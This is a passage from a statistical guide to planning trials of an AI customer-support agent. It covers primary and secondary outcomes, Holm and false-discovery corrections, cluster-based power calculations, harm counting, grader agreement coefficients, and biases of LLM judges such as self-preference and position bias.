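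People can also improve an intermediate measure directly. Woodruff points out that a firm can cut its approval times by making code easier to review or by approving it without reading it, and a dashboard would show the same improvement either way. Similarly, an agent can cut handling time by closing tickets too early.

A sensible rule is to choose as the primary outcome the last one in the chain that the study can measure reliably before it ends. For the support firm, that is correct resolution. Customer retention matters more, but it takes longer to observe and depends on much besides support. The plan should also include intermediate outcomes as secondary ones, because they can explain a disappointing result. Chen and Stratton needed the data on reviews to explain what happened to the extra code.

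### Secondary outcomes and several tests

A plan with one primary outcome and one test needs no correction for multiple testing. If the plan has two primary outcomes, such as correct resolutions and customer ratings, and counts the agent as successful only when both improve, the risk of a false positive doesn't rise, but power falls. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. If an improvement in either outcome counts as success, the risk of a false positive nearly doubles, and the firm has to correct for it.

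The firm also has four secondary outcomes. Suppose their p-values come out as follows:

| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling time | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Reopened tickets | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Customer ratings | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Escalations | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, three of the four are significant at the 5% level.

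Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive across the four outcomes to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/4, the second with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value for handling time is below its threshold, but the next one, for reopened tickets, is not, so only handling time counts as significant.

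Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient, because it aims only to keep false positives to 5% of the significant findings on average. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg version sets thresholds of 0.05 × 1/4, 0.05 × 2/4 and so on, from the smallest p-value up. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here, handling time and reopened tickets are both significant. The guarantee assumes that the outcomes are independent or tend to move together, an assumption Holm's method doesn't need.

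A third approach is to combine the outcomes into an index. The analyst measures each one in standard deviations, reverses the sign where lower is better, averages them and runs a single test. This can detect a small improvement that appears in every measure, but it can hide a trade-off. If handling time improves by 0.3 standard deviations and ratings worsen by 0.3, an index of the two shows no change. On Taobao, the agent made chats faster but lowered ratings on the simple ones. An index could have hidden that trade-off, which was the most useful finding.

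Holm's method suits claims that a vendor will advertise, because a single false one can mislead buyers. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a long list of leads to follow up, and an index suits several imperfect measures of the same thing. Whichever the firm chooses, the plan should list every outcome in the group, since an analyst could later loosen the thresholds by dropping outcomes with weak results.

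### The smallest effect that would matter

In a large enough trial, an agent's effect on the rate of correct resolutions could be statistically significant at half a percentage point, yet too small to change any decision. The plan should therefore state the smallest effect that would change a decision and explain where that number comes from.

Suppose the agent costs $1.20 a ticket, including the licence and the time spent checking its replies, and each wrongly handled ticket costs the firm $20 in repeat contacts and refunds. Ignoring any time saved, the agent pays for itself if it raises correct resolutions by

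1.20 / 20 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

A trial that can't reliably detect a 6-point effect probably won't settle whether to buy the agent. Researchers also need this threshold to interpret a null result, because without it they can't tell whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

### How many teams, and how many tickets

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find, where "usually" means with 80% power. For a share such as correct resolutions, with equal arms, it is approximately

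MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( 2p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (k × m) ).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here p is the share without the agent, k is the number of teams in each arm, and m is the number of graded tickets per team. The within-team correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two tickets from the same team are than two from different teams.

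The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the estimate. Tickets from one team share the same staff and leader, so the hundredth ticket reveals less than the first. With ρ = 0.02 and 100 tickets per team, the design effect is

1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98,

so the 2,000 graded tickets in each arm carry as much information as about 670 independent ones.

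A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it means that the teams' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points around the average of 70%. The design effect makes a large difference to what the trial can find:

| Design | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 20 teams per arm, 100 tickets each, grouping ignored | 4.1 points |
| The same, with grouping included | 7.0 points |
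| 20 teams per arm, 200 tickets each | 6.4 points |
| 20 teams per arm, unlimited tickets | 5.7 points |
| 40 teams per arm, 100 tickets each | 5.0 points |

Doubling the number of teams helps more than grading an unlimited number of tickets. With so few teams, an exact calculation gives about 7.2 points instead of 7.0.

Ignoring grouping in the analysis as well as in the planning also leads to false positives. The calculated standard error will be 1.4 points when the true one is 2.5, so an agent with no effect will produce a "significant" result about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

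The firm needs to detect 6 points, can detect 7, and has no more teams. It could assign individual workers instead, but they share the time that the agent saves. A better solution is to adjust for how well each team did before the trial, since much of the noise comes from lasting differences between teams. If a team's success rate before the trial has a correlation of 0.6 with its rate during the trial, the adjustment removes 0.6² = 36% of the variance and lowers the minimum detectable effect to

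7.0 × √0.64 = 5.6 points.

This requires grading about 100 old tickets per team. The firm needs to grade old tickets anyway to estimate ρ, and a wrong guess would be a serious mistake. If ρ were 0.05, the unadjusted figure would be 9.9 points.

A trial that is too small can exaggerate a real benefit as well as miss it. Suppose the agent really adds 4 points and the firm makes no adjustment. The trial will find a significant gain only about 36% of the time. When it does, the estimate will be at least 4.9 points, because nothing smaller would be significant. Every trial that finds a significant gain would therefore exaggerate the benefit, and the vendor could advertise the inflated figure without being dishonest. Grading mistakes make small effects even harder to detect.

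### Harms as outcomes

An agent can raise the rate of correct resolutions and still occasionally cause serious harm. Researchers who leave harms out of the plan can decide afterwards which events were serious enough to mention. Routine records may not capture these harms. In Chen and Stratton's revised paper, bug reports did not change significantly, but Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages, which are far more serious than most bugs.

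The plan should define an incident as precisely as it defines the primary outcome. The support firm could count any message that discloses another customer's data, promises a payment the customer isn't entitled to, or gives advice that could injure someone. The definition has to cover both arms, because people do these things too.

The firm's two safety monitors read the agent's transcripts every day, but nobody reads the other arm's messages as closely, so the monitors would find more mistakes in the agent arm even if both arms made equally many. The firm should therefore compare the arms using only the random sample of tickets that graders read in both, and report the monitors' findings separately.

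Serious incidents may be so rare that the sample contains none. The rule of three shows what that means. If each ticket independently has a probability r of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n tickets is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n.

With no incidents in 2,000 independent tickets, the true rate could still be as high as 3/2,000 = 0.15%. At a firm with 500,000 tickets a year, that would be 750 incidents.

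Grouped tickets weaken this bound. If one page of the manual is wrong, the agent may give the same dangerous answer to everyone who asks about that product, while teams that don't handle the product never see the problem. If incidents cluster within teams as much as correct resolutions do, the 2,000 tickets carry as much information as about 670 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3/670 = 0.45%. In the extreme case, each team either has the problem or doesn't, so the firm has only 20 independent observations. Finding no incidents would still be compatible with a problem in 14% of teams.

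Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to call any difference significant, so a firm that grouped harms with its secondary outcomes could hide a harm by adding more outcomes to the list. It is safer to report every harm without this correction, along with the number of incidents and the highest rate consistent with the data.

### The plan's entry on outcomes and sample size

For the support firm:

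- **Primary outcome.** The share of graded tickets correctly resolved within 14 days of arrival. A ticket counts if a grader finds the answer right under company policy and the customer does not return with the same problem in that time. Higher is better, and the test is two-sided.
- **Sample.** The data office draws 100 tickets at random from each team's tickets over the 12 weeks. We compute each team's share and give all teams equal weight.
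- **Missing data.** If our last message asked the customer for something and got no reply, the ticket counts as not resolved. So does a ticket still open after 14 days. If the record is lost, we draw another ticket and report how many we replaced in each arm.
- **Fallback.** If graders can't finish the sample, we use the tickets they graded, in the random order in which the data office drew them.
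- **Secondary outcomes.** Handling time (lower is better), reopened tickets (lower), customer ratings (higher) and escalations (no prediction). We use Holm's method across these four. Everything else, including results for subgroups, is exploratory.
- **Smallest effect that matters.** 6 percentage points, the level at which the agent pays for itself. The attached sheet shows the costs.
- **Sample size.** 20 teams per arm, with 80% power and a 5% threshold. Old tickets gave a success rate of 70% and a within-team correlation of 0.02. The minimum detectable effect is about 7 points, or 5.6 after we adjust for each team's success rate before the trial.
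- **Harms.** An incident is a message that discloses another customer's data, promises a payment the customer isn't entitled to, or gives advice that could injure someone. Graders record incidents in the sample from both arms. Safety monitors, staff and customers can report others at any time, and we list those separately.
- **Reporting harms.** We give the number of incidents in each arm and the highest rate compatible with it, allowing for grouping. We do not correct these results for the number of tests.

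## Measuring whether graders agree

The support firm's ticket system records how many customers came back, but a grader has to read the ticket to decide whether the answer was right under company policy. Most work that firms give to agents also needs a grader, because a market report or a letter to a customer has no answer key. Graders can be people, programs (which can check code by running it) or LLM judges, language models that score the work.

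If two graders mark the same ticket separately and disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rules are unclear. Researchers therefore have more than one grader mark some of the tickets and measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much the graders agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the marks are right, because graders can share a mistake, but frequent disagreement means many marks are unreliable.

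The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of tickets that both graders mark the same way. It can be high by chance alone. If two graders each mark a random 94% of tickets as correct without opening them, they will still agree on about 89% of tickets (0.94² + 0.06²).

### Four coefficients

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

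If the graders mark shares a and b of the tickets as correct, the agreement expected by chance is p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It is suitable when two graders sort the same items into categories.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

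α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the marks among the tickets. On a five-point scale, alpha can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it as the standard measure because it works with any number of graders and with missing marks. It therefore suits a team whose members each grade only some of the tickets.

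Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, this term is p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the graders mark as correct. AC1 is meant for cases where nearly all the items fall into one category, which can make kappa very low.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores, such as a quality rating out of 100. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, and how much from the graders and noise. There are several versions, so the plan has to name one. A version for absolute agreement falls if one grader is always ten points stricter, while a version for consistency does not. Researchers can also report the reliability of one grader or of the graders' average, and the second is higher. If the ICC for one grader is 0.5, the ICC for the average of nine is

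(9 × 0.5) / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 0.9.

A firm that will use one grader per item should not advertise the 0.9. The difference between the reliability of an averaged score and that of a single grader matters less when graders agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses. The ICC of their average was 0.996, and the average correlation between two of them was almost as high, at 0.967.

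### The same tickets, 0.29 or 0.91

Suppose the support firm tests two graders on 200 tickets that ask simple questions about delivery dates, which staff nearly always answer correctly. Both graders mark 180 tickets correct and 4 wrong. They disagree on the other 16, with each grader marking 8 correct that the other marks wrong. Raw agreement is 184/200, or 92%, and each grader marks 188 tickets, or 94%, correct.

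For kappa, p_e = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

For AC1, p_e = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

The whole gap comes from the chance term. Kappa assumes that chance alone would produce 89% agreement, and AC1 assumes 11%. Two more cases show how the coefficients behave:

| Tickets and graders | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
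|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tickets, 94% marked correct | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary tickets, 70% marked correct | 92% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Graders who mark 94% correct without reading | 89% | 0 | 0.87 |

Alpha is almost identical to kappa in all three.

Gwet explains the objection to kappa in the textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* (AgreeStat). Cohen's p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two graders' marks are independent, and they are not independent when both graders read the same ticket. The objection is fair, since most of the 180 shared marks surely reflect tickets that really were correct. But the last row of the table shows a serious problem with AC1, because graders who read nothing score 0.87 and the real graders score only 0.91.

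A trial needs graders who can tell wrong answers from right ones. Here each grader marked 12 tickets as wrong, but only 4 were the same tickets, so when one grader found a mistake, the other agreed a third of the time. Kappa is low because of this weak agreement on mistakes, while AC1 remains high despite it.

The firm should therefore report the four counts, kappa or alpha with a confidence interval, and how often the second grader agrees when the first marks a ticket wrong. It can also report AC1, but not as the only measure of agreement. The interval matters because kappa depends heavily on the few tickets marked wrong. Here the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.54.

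Kappa and AC1 also differ in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair judging schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can mislead when more than about 60% of items fall into one category, and recommends AC1 in those cases. The support firm's ordinary tickets exceed that threshold, with 70% in one category, but the two coefficients are still close at that level. The firm should test its graders on the ordinary mix of tickets because they will grade that mix in the trial.

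### Where the thresholds came from

Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch (1977) introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted benchmarks for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The two chose the same category for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients.

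Agreement on the 200 simple tickets is "fair" by these labels if the firm reports kappa and "almost perfect" if it reports AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the labels do not apply to AC1.

The other common rule accepts reliability of 0.8 or more and tolerates 0.67 to 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 remark about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. The remark rests on the assumption that disagreements are random.

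Reidsma and Carletta simulated graders who made random mistakes and graders who overused one label. They trained a model on the simulated labels and compared its measured accuracy with its true accuracy. Random mistakes did little harm to what the model learned. But when the graders overused one label, the model learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be too high even at a kappa above 0.8. A firm should therefore look at where its graders disagree. If 12 of the 16 split tickets concern refunds, the grading instructions are probably unclear about refunds, which an overall coefficient would not reveal.

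The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. For a trial, a minimum level of agreement is easier to defend if it is based on how much grading errors damage the result.

### What equal errors cost

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and catches 80% of bad ones, in both arms. The true share of good answers is 70% without the agent and 77% with it. The grader will report

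- without the agent: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69.0%;
- with the agent: 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.20 = 73.9%.

The measured effect is 4.9 percentage points instead of the true 7, even though the grader treated both arms alike. Errors that are equally common in both arms multiply the effect by the sum of the two rates minus one, here 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. They can't create an effect where there is none, but a grader who favours one arm can.

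The shrinkage could still lead the firm to the wrong decision. The agent pays for itself if it adds 6 points, so an agent that adds 7 is worth buying, but a measured gain of 4.9 would suggest that it isn't. The shrinkage also reduces the trial's power. A trial with 80% power to detect a 7-point difference in graded results has only about 50% power when the difference shows up as 4.9.

Kappa gives a rough estimate of the shrinkage. Two graders with these error rates, making mistakes independently, would agree on 78% of tickets and have a kappa of 0.48. If wrongly passed and wrongly failed tickets roughly balance, the measured effect is about √κ times the true effect, here √0.48 = 0.69. At a minimum kappa of 0.70, the multiplier would be √0.70 = 0.84, so a 7-point effect would appear as about 5.9 points. This rule fails if graders share a misunderstanding.

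### How many graders, and how many tickets to grade twice

The firm could have two graders mark every ticket and a third decide when they disagree, which is equivalent to a majority vote of three. If the graders' mistakes are independent, the panel passes 97% of good answers and catches 90% of bad ones, and the measured effect is 6.1 points instead of the true 7. Only 22% of tickets need the third grader, so each ticket takes about 2.2 gradings on average.

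For roughly the cost of a panel, the firm could grade twice as many tickets once each. The panel would raise power only from 50% to about 55%, and the extra tickets would raise it to about 57%. Much of the noise comes from lasting differences between teams, and better grading makes both those differences and the effect more visible. The reason to use a panel is that it estimates the size of the effect more accurately, which matters when the decision depends on a figure like 6 points.

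To reduce grading work, the firm can have one person grade most tickets and two people grade a random share. If kappa is 0.70, the margin of error is about ±0.08 with 400 double-graded tickets and about ±0.15 with 100. The double-graded tickets should come from every team, and the firm should report agreement for each arm.

The firm can also correct for the errors. If experts establish the right mark for a random sample of tickets, the firm can estimate the 90% and the 80% and divide the measured effect by 0.70. This restores the 7 points but widens the confidence interval by at least the same factor, so it doesn't restore the lost power.

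### Repeatable judges can be biased

An LLM judge can cheaply mark every ticket several times, and it will often give the same mark each time. This consistency is called test-retest reliability, or repeatability. It is easy to mistake for validity, which means measuring the right thing.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. In one test, judges chose the better of two answers and saw each pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would pick the first answer half of the time. Position bias is how far a judge's rate differed from one half. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Other judges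 had almost no position bias, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004.

A judge that marks one ticket at a time can't have this bias, but it could just as consistently pass any reply that sounds polite. Running it again would repeat the mistake, so three runs of one judge don't count as three graders.

Norman and colleagues also warn against raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the judge with the highest kappa matched people's verdicts 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but part of it arises because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. With three equally likely verdicts, correcting 85% agreement for chance alone would give a kappa of about 0.77.

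Agreement depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where people gave their preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. A vendor's benchmark figure is therefore a poor guide to how its judge will do on the support firm's tickets.

### Human agreement as the ceiling

Human graders disagree with each other, so even a very good automated judge can't agree perfectly with all of them. Researchers therefore increasingly compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI, the judge agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.76.

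This comparison is fair only if the judge and the humans are tested the same way, and often they aren't. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that the average score from three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three people, and described this as at least as high as the 0.71 between individual people. But averaging removes noise, so the 0.71 should be compared with the correlation between one judge and one person, which was about 0.65.

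*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with humans on equal terms by holding out one human at a time and measuring that person's agreement with the median of the others. In one dataset, nine students rated how readable pieces of code were. The judge's agreement with the students' median was 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha), lower than a held-out student's agreement with the median of the others, which was 0.40. Comparing the judge's 0.28 with the students' agreement with each other, which was 0.23, would have made the judge seem better than a human.

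Across three software tasks, the best judges from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall, though for readability the gap could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better. Judges seemed to beat humans on the items that people disputed most, but choosing items on which people disagree automatically lowers the human score. When He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that human also appeared to beat the others.

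The ceiling also depends on whether the human graders discussed their ratings. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, had three experts rate suggestions for improving websites. The experts' kappa was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after they debated their differences. The researchers used 0.72 as the ceiling, so their judge's kappa of 0.48 came to 67% of human agreement. With 0.38 as the ceiling, it would have been about 126%. Agreement after a debate partly reflects persuasion, so the plan should base the ceiling on independent ratings.

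Finally, the plan has to specify which people the judge will be compared with and how their ratings will be combined. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

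DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet carried out this step. In a small enough sample, almost any judge would pass. A stricter rule would require the confidence interval for the difference to rule out the judge's agreement being more than, say, 0.10 below the experts'.

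### Rubrics, training and disputes

A rubric is the written instructions that graders follow. It should cover cases graders are likely to disagree on, such as an answer that is right but incomplete, or one that follows a policy that changed that week. It should leave out anything the firm can check in its database, such as whether the customer came back. If the firm compares human graders with an LLM judge, both should get the same instructions. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human graders received the judge's exact prompt and couldn't see each other's marks or the judge's.

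Graders should practise on old tickets until they reach the minimum level of agreement. If the firm rewrites the rubric after a failed test, it should use different tickets for the next test, since graders will remember the ones they have already graded.

Researchers also need a rule for splits. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both people flag it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) is strict in the other direction and takes the lower of two scores. The choice can change the result a great deal. With the error rates used above and a true success rate of 70%:

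| A ticket is correct if | Measured success rate | A 7-point effect appears as |
|---|---|---|
| both graders pass it | 58% | 5.4 points |
| either grader passes it | 80% | 4.4 points |
| two of three graders pass it | 71% | 6.1 points |

The plan must also specify what happens if agreement falls below the minimum. The firm could add graders, or it could treat the outcome as a diagnostic instead of a headline result. The study of circuit explainers did the latter for a measure on which its judges and human graders had a kappa of only 0.48. In either case, the firm should check agreement before anyone learns which teams had the agent.

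### The plan's entry on grading

For the support firm:

- **Rubric.** Version 3, attached, with 25 marked examples. Graders decide only whether the answer was right under the policy in force that day. The ticket system determines whether the customer came back.
- **Graders and training.** Four people who know the policy. They practised on 100 old tickets, then marked another 200 separately and reached an alpha of 0.76.
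- **Share double-graded.** The data office assigns tickets to graders at random. A second grader marks 10 of each team's 100 tickets, or 400 in all, without seeing the first mark.
- **Coefficient.** Krippendorff's alpha for two categories, with a 95% confidence interval. We also publish the counts, the raw agreement, AC1, and how often the second grader agrees that a ticket is wrong. We give all of these for each arm as well.
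- **Minimum.** An alpha of 0.70, at which we expect to measure about 84% of any true effect.
- **Disputes.** A third grader marks the split tickets without seeing the earlier marks, and the majority decides. We calculate alpha from the marks given before this step.
- **If we miss the minimum.** The data office calculates alpha before it releases the list of arms. If alpha is between 0.50 and 0.70, a second grader marks the other 3,600 tickets and a third settles the splits. If it is below 0.50, we treat the result for correct resolutions as exploratory. We do not change the rubric during the trial.
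- **Correction for errors.** Two policy specialists agree on the right mark for 300 randomly chosen tickets. We use these to estimate the graders' error rates and report a corrected effect as a secondary result, which we compare with the 6-point threshold.
- **LLM judge.** People give every mark that counts towards the primary outcome. An LLM judge marks the same tickets for exploratory use, with the same rubric. We report its alpha with each grader beside the graders' alpha with each other.

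## Keeping graders independent

Graders who all slightly favour the agent will agree with each other, so a high agreement coefficient doesn't show that their marks are fair. A grader can lack independence in three ways. Financial dependence means the vendor employs or pays the grader. Informational dependence means the grader can tell which arm a ticket came from. Technical dependence means an LLM judge and the agent run on models from the same family, which is a line of related models from one developer.

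### How unequal errors create an effect

Equal grading errors only shrink an effect, but errors that are more common in one arm can create one. Suppose the support firm's agent does nothing, so 30% of answers are bad in both arms. A grader passes 90% of good answers everywhere, but passes 20% of the bad answers from teams without the agent and 25% of those from teams with it. The measured success rates are

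- without the agent: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69.0%;
- with the agent: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 70.5%.

The grader's bias alone produces a false effect of 1.5 percentage points. If the grader were also 5 points more generous to the agent teams' good answers, the false effect would be 5 points, close to the 6 points at which the agent pays for itself.

Grading bias in the agent's favor doesn't average out over many tickets as random mistakes do, and a larger trial makes it more likely to produce a false positive. The support firm's unadjusted estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so with a 1.5-point bias, an agent with no effect would show a significant gain in about 9% of trials, compared with 2.5% without the bias. With 25 times as many teams, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points and the false positive rate would rise to 85%.

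The bias is also much harder to detect afterwards than to prevent by keeping the graders independent from the start. If specialists re-mark 150 tickets from each arm, only about 45 in each will be bad, so the margin of error on the difference between the two false-pass rates will be about ±17 percentage points.

### Financial dependence: the evidence from drug trials

The best evidence on sponsors comes from medicine. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

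Across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage over the alternatives it was tested against was 49% larger when its maker was involved in the trial. This figure comes from comparing trials of the same drugs. Companies tend to fund trials of their more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials would mix the effects of those choices with the sponsor's influence on the result.

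In these double-blind trials, neither the patients nor the clinicians who scored their symptoms were supposed to know who was taking which drug. Most of the sponsorship effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen favourable doses, patients or trial lengths. The effect shrank once journals required registration, but other reporting norms also changed around that time.

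The drug-trial evidence shows that a sponsor can distort the published record even when the graders are blind, so the plan also has to commit the firm to publishing. The evidence doesn't show that paid graders give higher marks. An AI vendor that grades its own agent without blinding can also influence the grades themselves, which blinding largely prevented in the drug trials.

### Informational dependence: labels and style

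A label can change an LLM judge's score even when the work is identical. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score the selections from 1 to 7. Some prompts described a selection as the judge's own and others attributed it to another language model, whether or not this was true. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average. The selection's true source had no significant effect.

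In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. Because a firm can't assume it knows whether a label will raise or lower scores, it should keep phrases such as "the AI agent's reply" out of the judge's prompt.

Removing labels may not be enough to blind graders, because length and style can also reveal which arm a reply came from. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which LLM judges tended to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones. The preference depended more on length and language than on whether the judge could identify the author. Long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. This matters for the support firm because one arm's replies will contain much more AI-written text than the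 other's.

### Technical dependence: judges from the agent's family

If a judge ranks its own model's answers first, the judge may be biased or the answers may be better. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers in this way, including those whose answers were among the weakest. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the gap.

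The same problem extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open-weight models (models anyone can download) in which no judge scored its own answers. They show how the obvious comparison goes wrong. The figures below are average scores in head-to-head comparisons, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5:

| Family | Score from its own family's judge | That judge's average score for the other families | Average score from the other judges |
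|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first column of scores with the third holds the answers fixed and shows the same bias, 0.076, in the Qwen and Yi judges. Comparing the first two columns makes the Qwen judge look very biased (a gap of 0.160) and the Yi judge fair (−0.004), because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's the worst. With the answers held fixed, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families. Much of it was associated with familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

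Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference on questions that the judge had answered wrongly. They checked whether the judge favoured its own wrong answer over a correct one more often than it favoured another model's wrong answer. This control removed about 90% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments that they reproduced. Most of the apparent self-preference was uncertainty about hard questions, but some models still favoured their own answers.

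A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is still a problem for a trial, because it may pass any fluent mistake, and an AI agent's mistakes tend to be fluent. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the model Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers.

Chae and colleagues found no self-preference when they hid the source and adjusted for quality and strictness. But their judges saw only lists of ready-made story elements, which had no writing style to recognise. Support tickets are much more like the medical answers than these lists.

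Choosing a more capable model as the judge doesn't reliably reduce self-preference bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having judges compare answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

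The firm should choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's, but it can't be sure it has done so if the vendor won't say which model the agent uses. A panel of judges from several families helps, but it can't remove biases they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of models' behavior matched the models' self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not.

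These studies mostly compare one model with another, so they don't show how much an agent would gain over human staff. The firm can check this by having judges from two model families grade the same set of its own tickets. If the judge from the agent's family measures an effect of 6 points and the other measures 2, the 4-point difference must come from the judges.

### How the choice of judge and prompt can produce a result

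Even with an unrelated judge, the firm has to choose a model, a prompt and a pass mark. Three models, four prompts and two pass marks give 24 versions of the result, all from the same stored transcripts.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with both human and model labels, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

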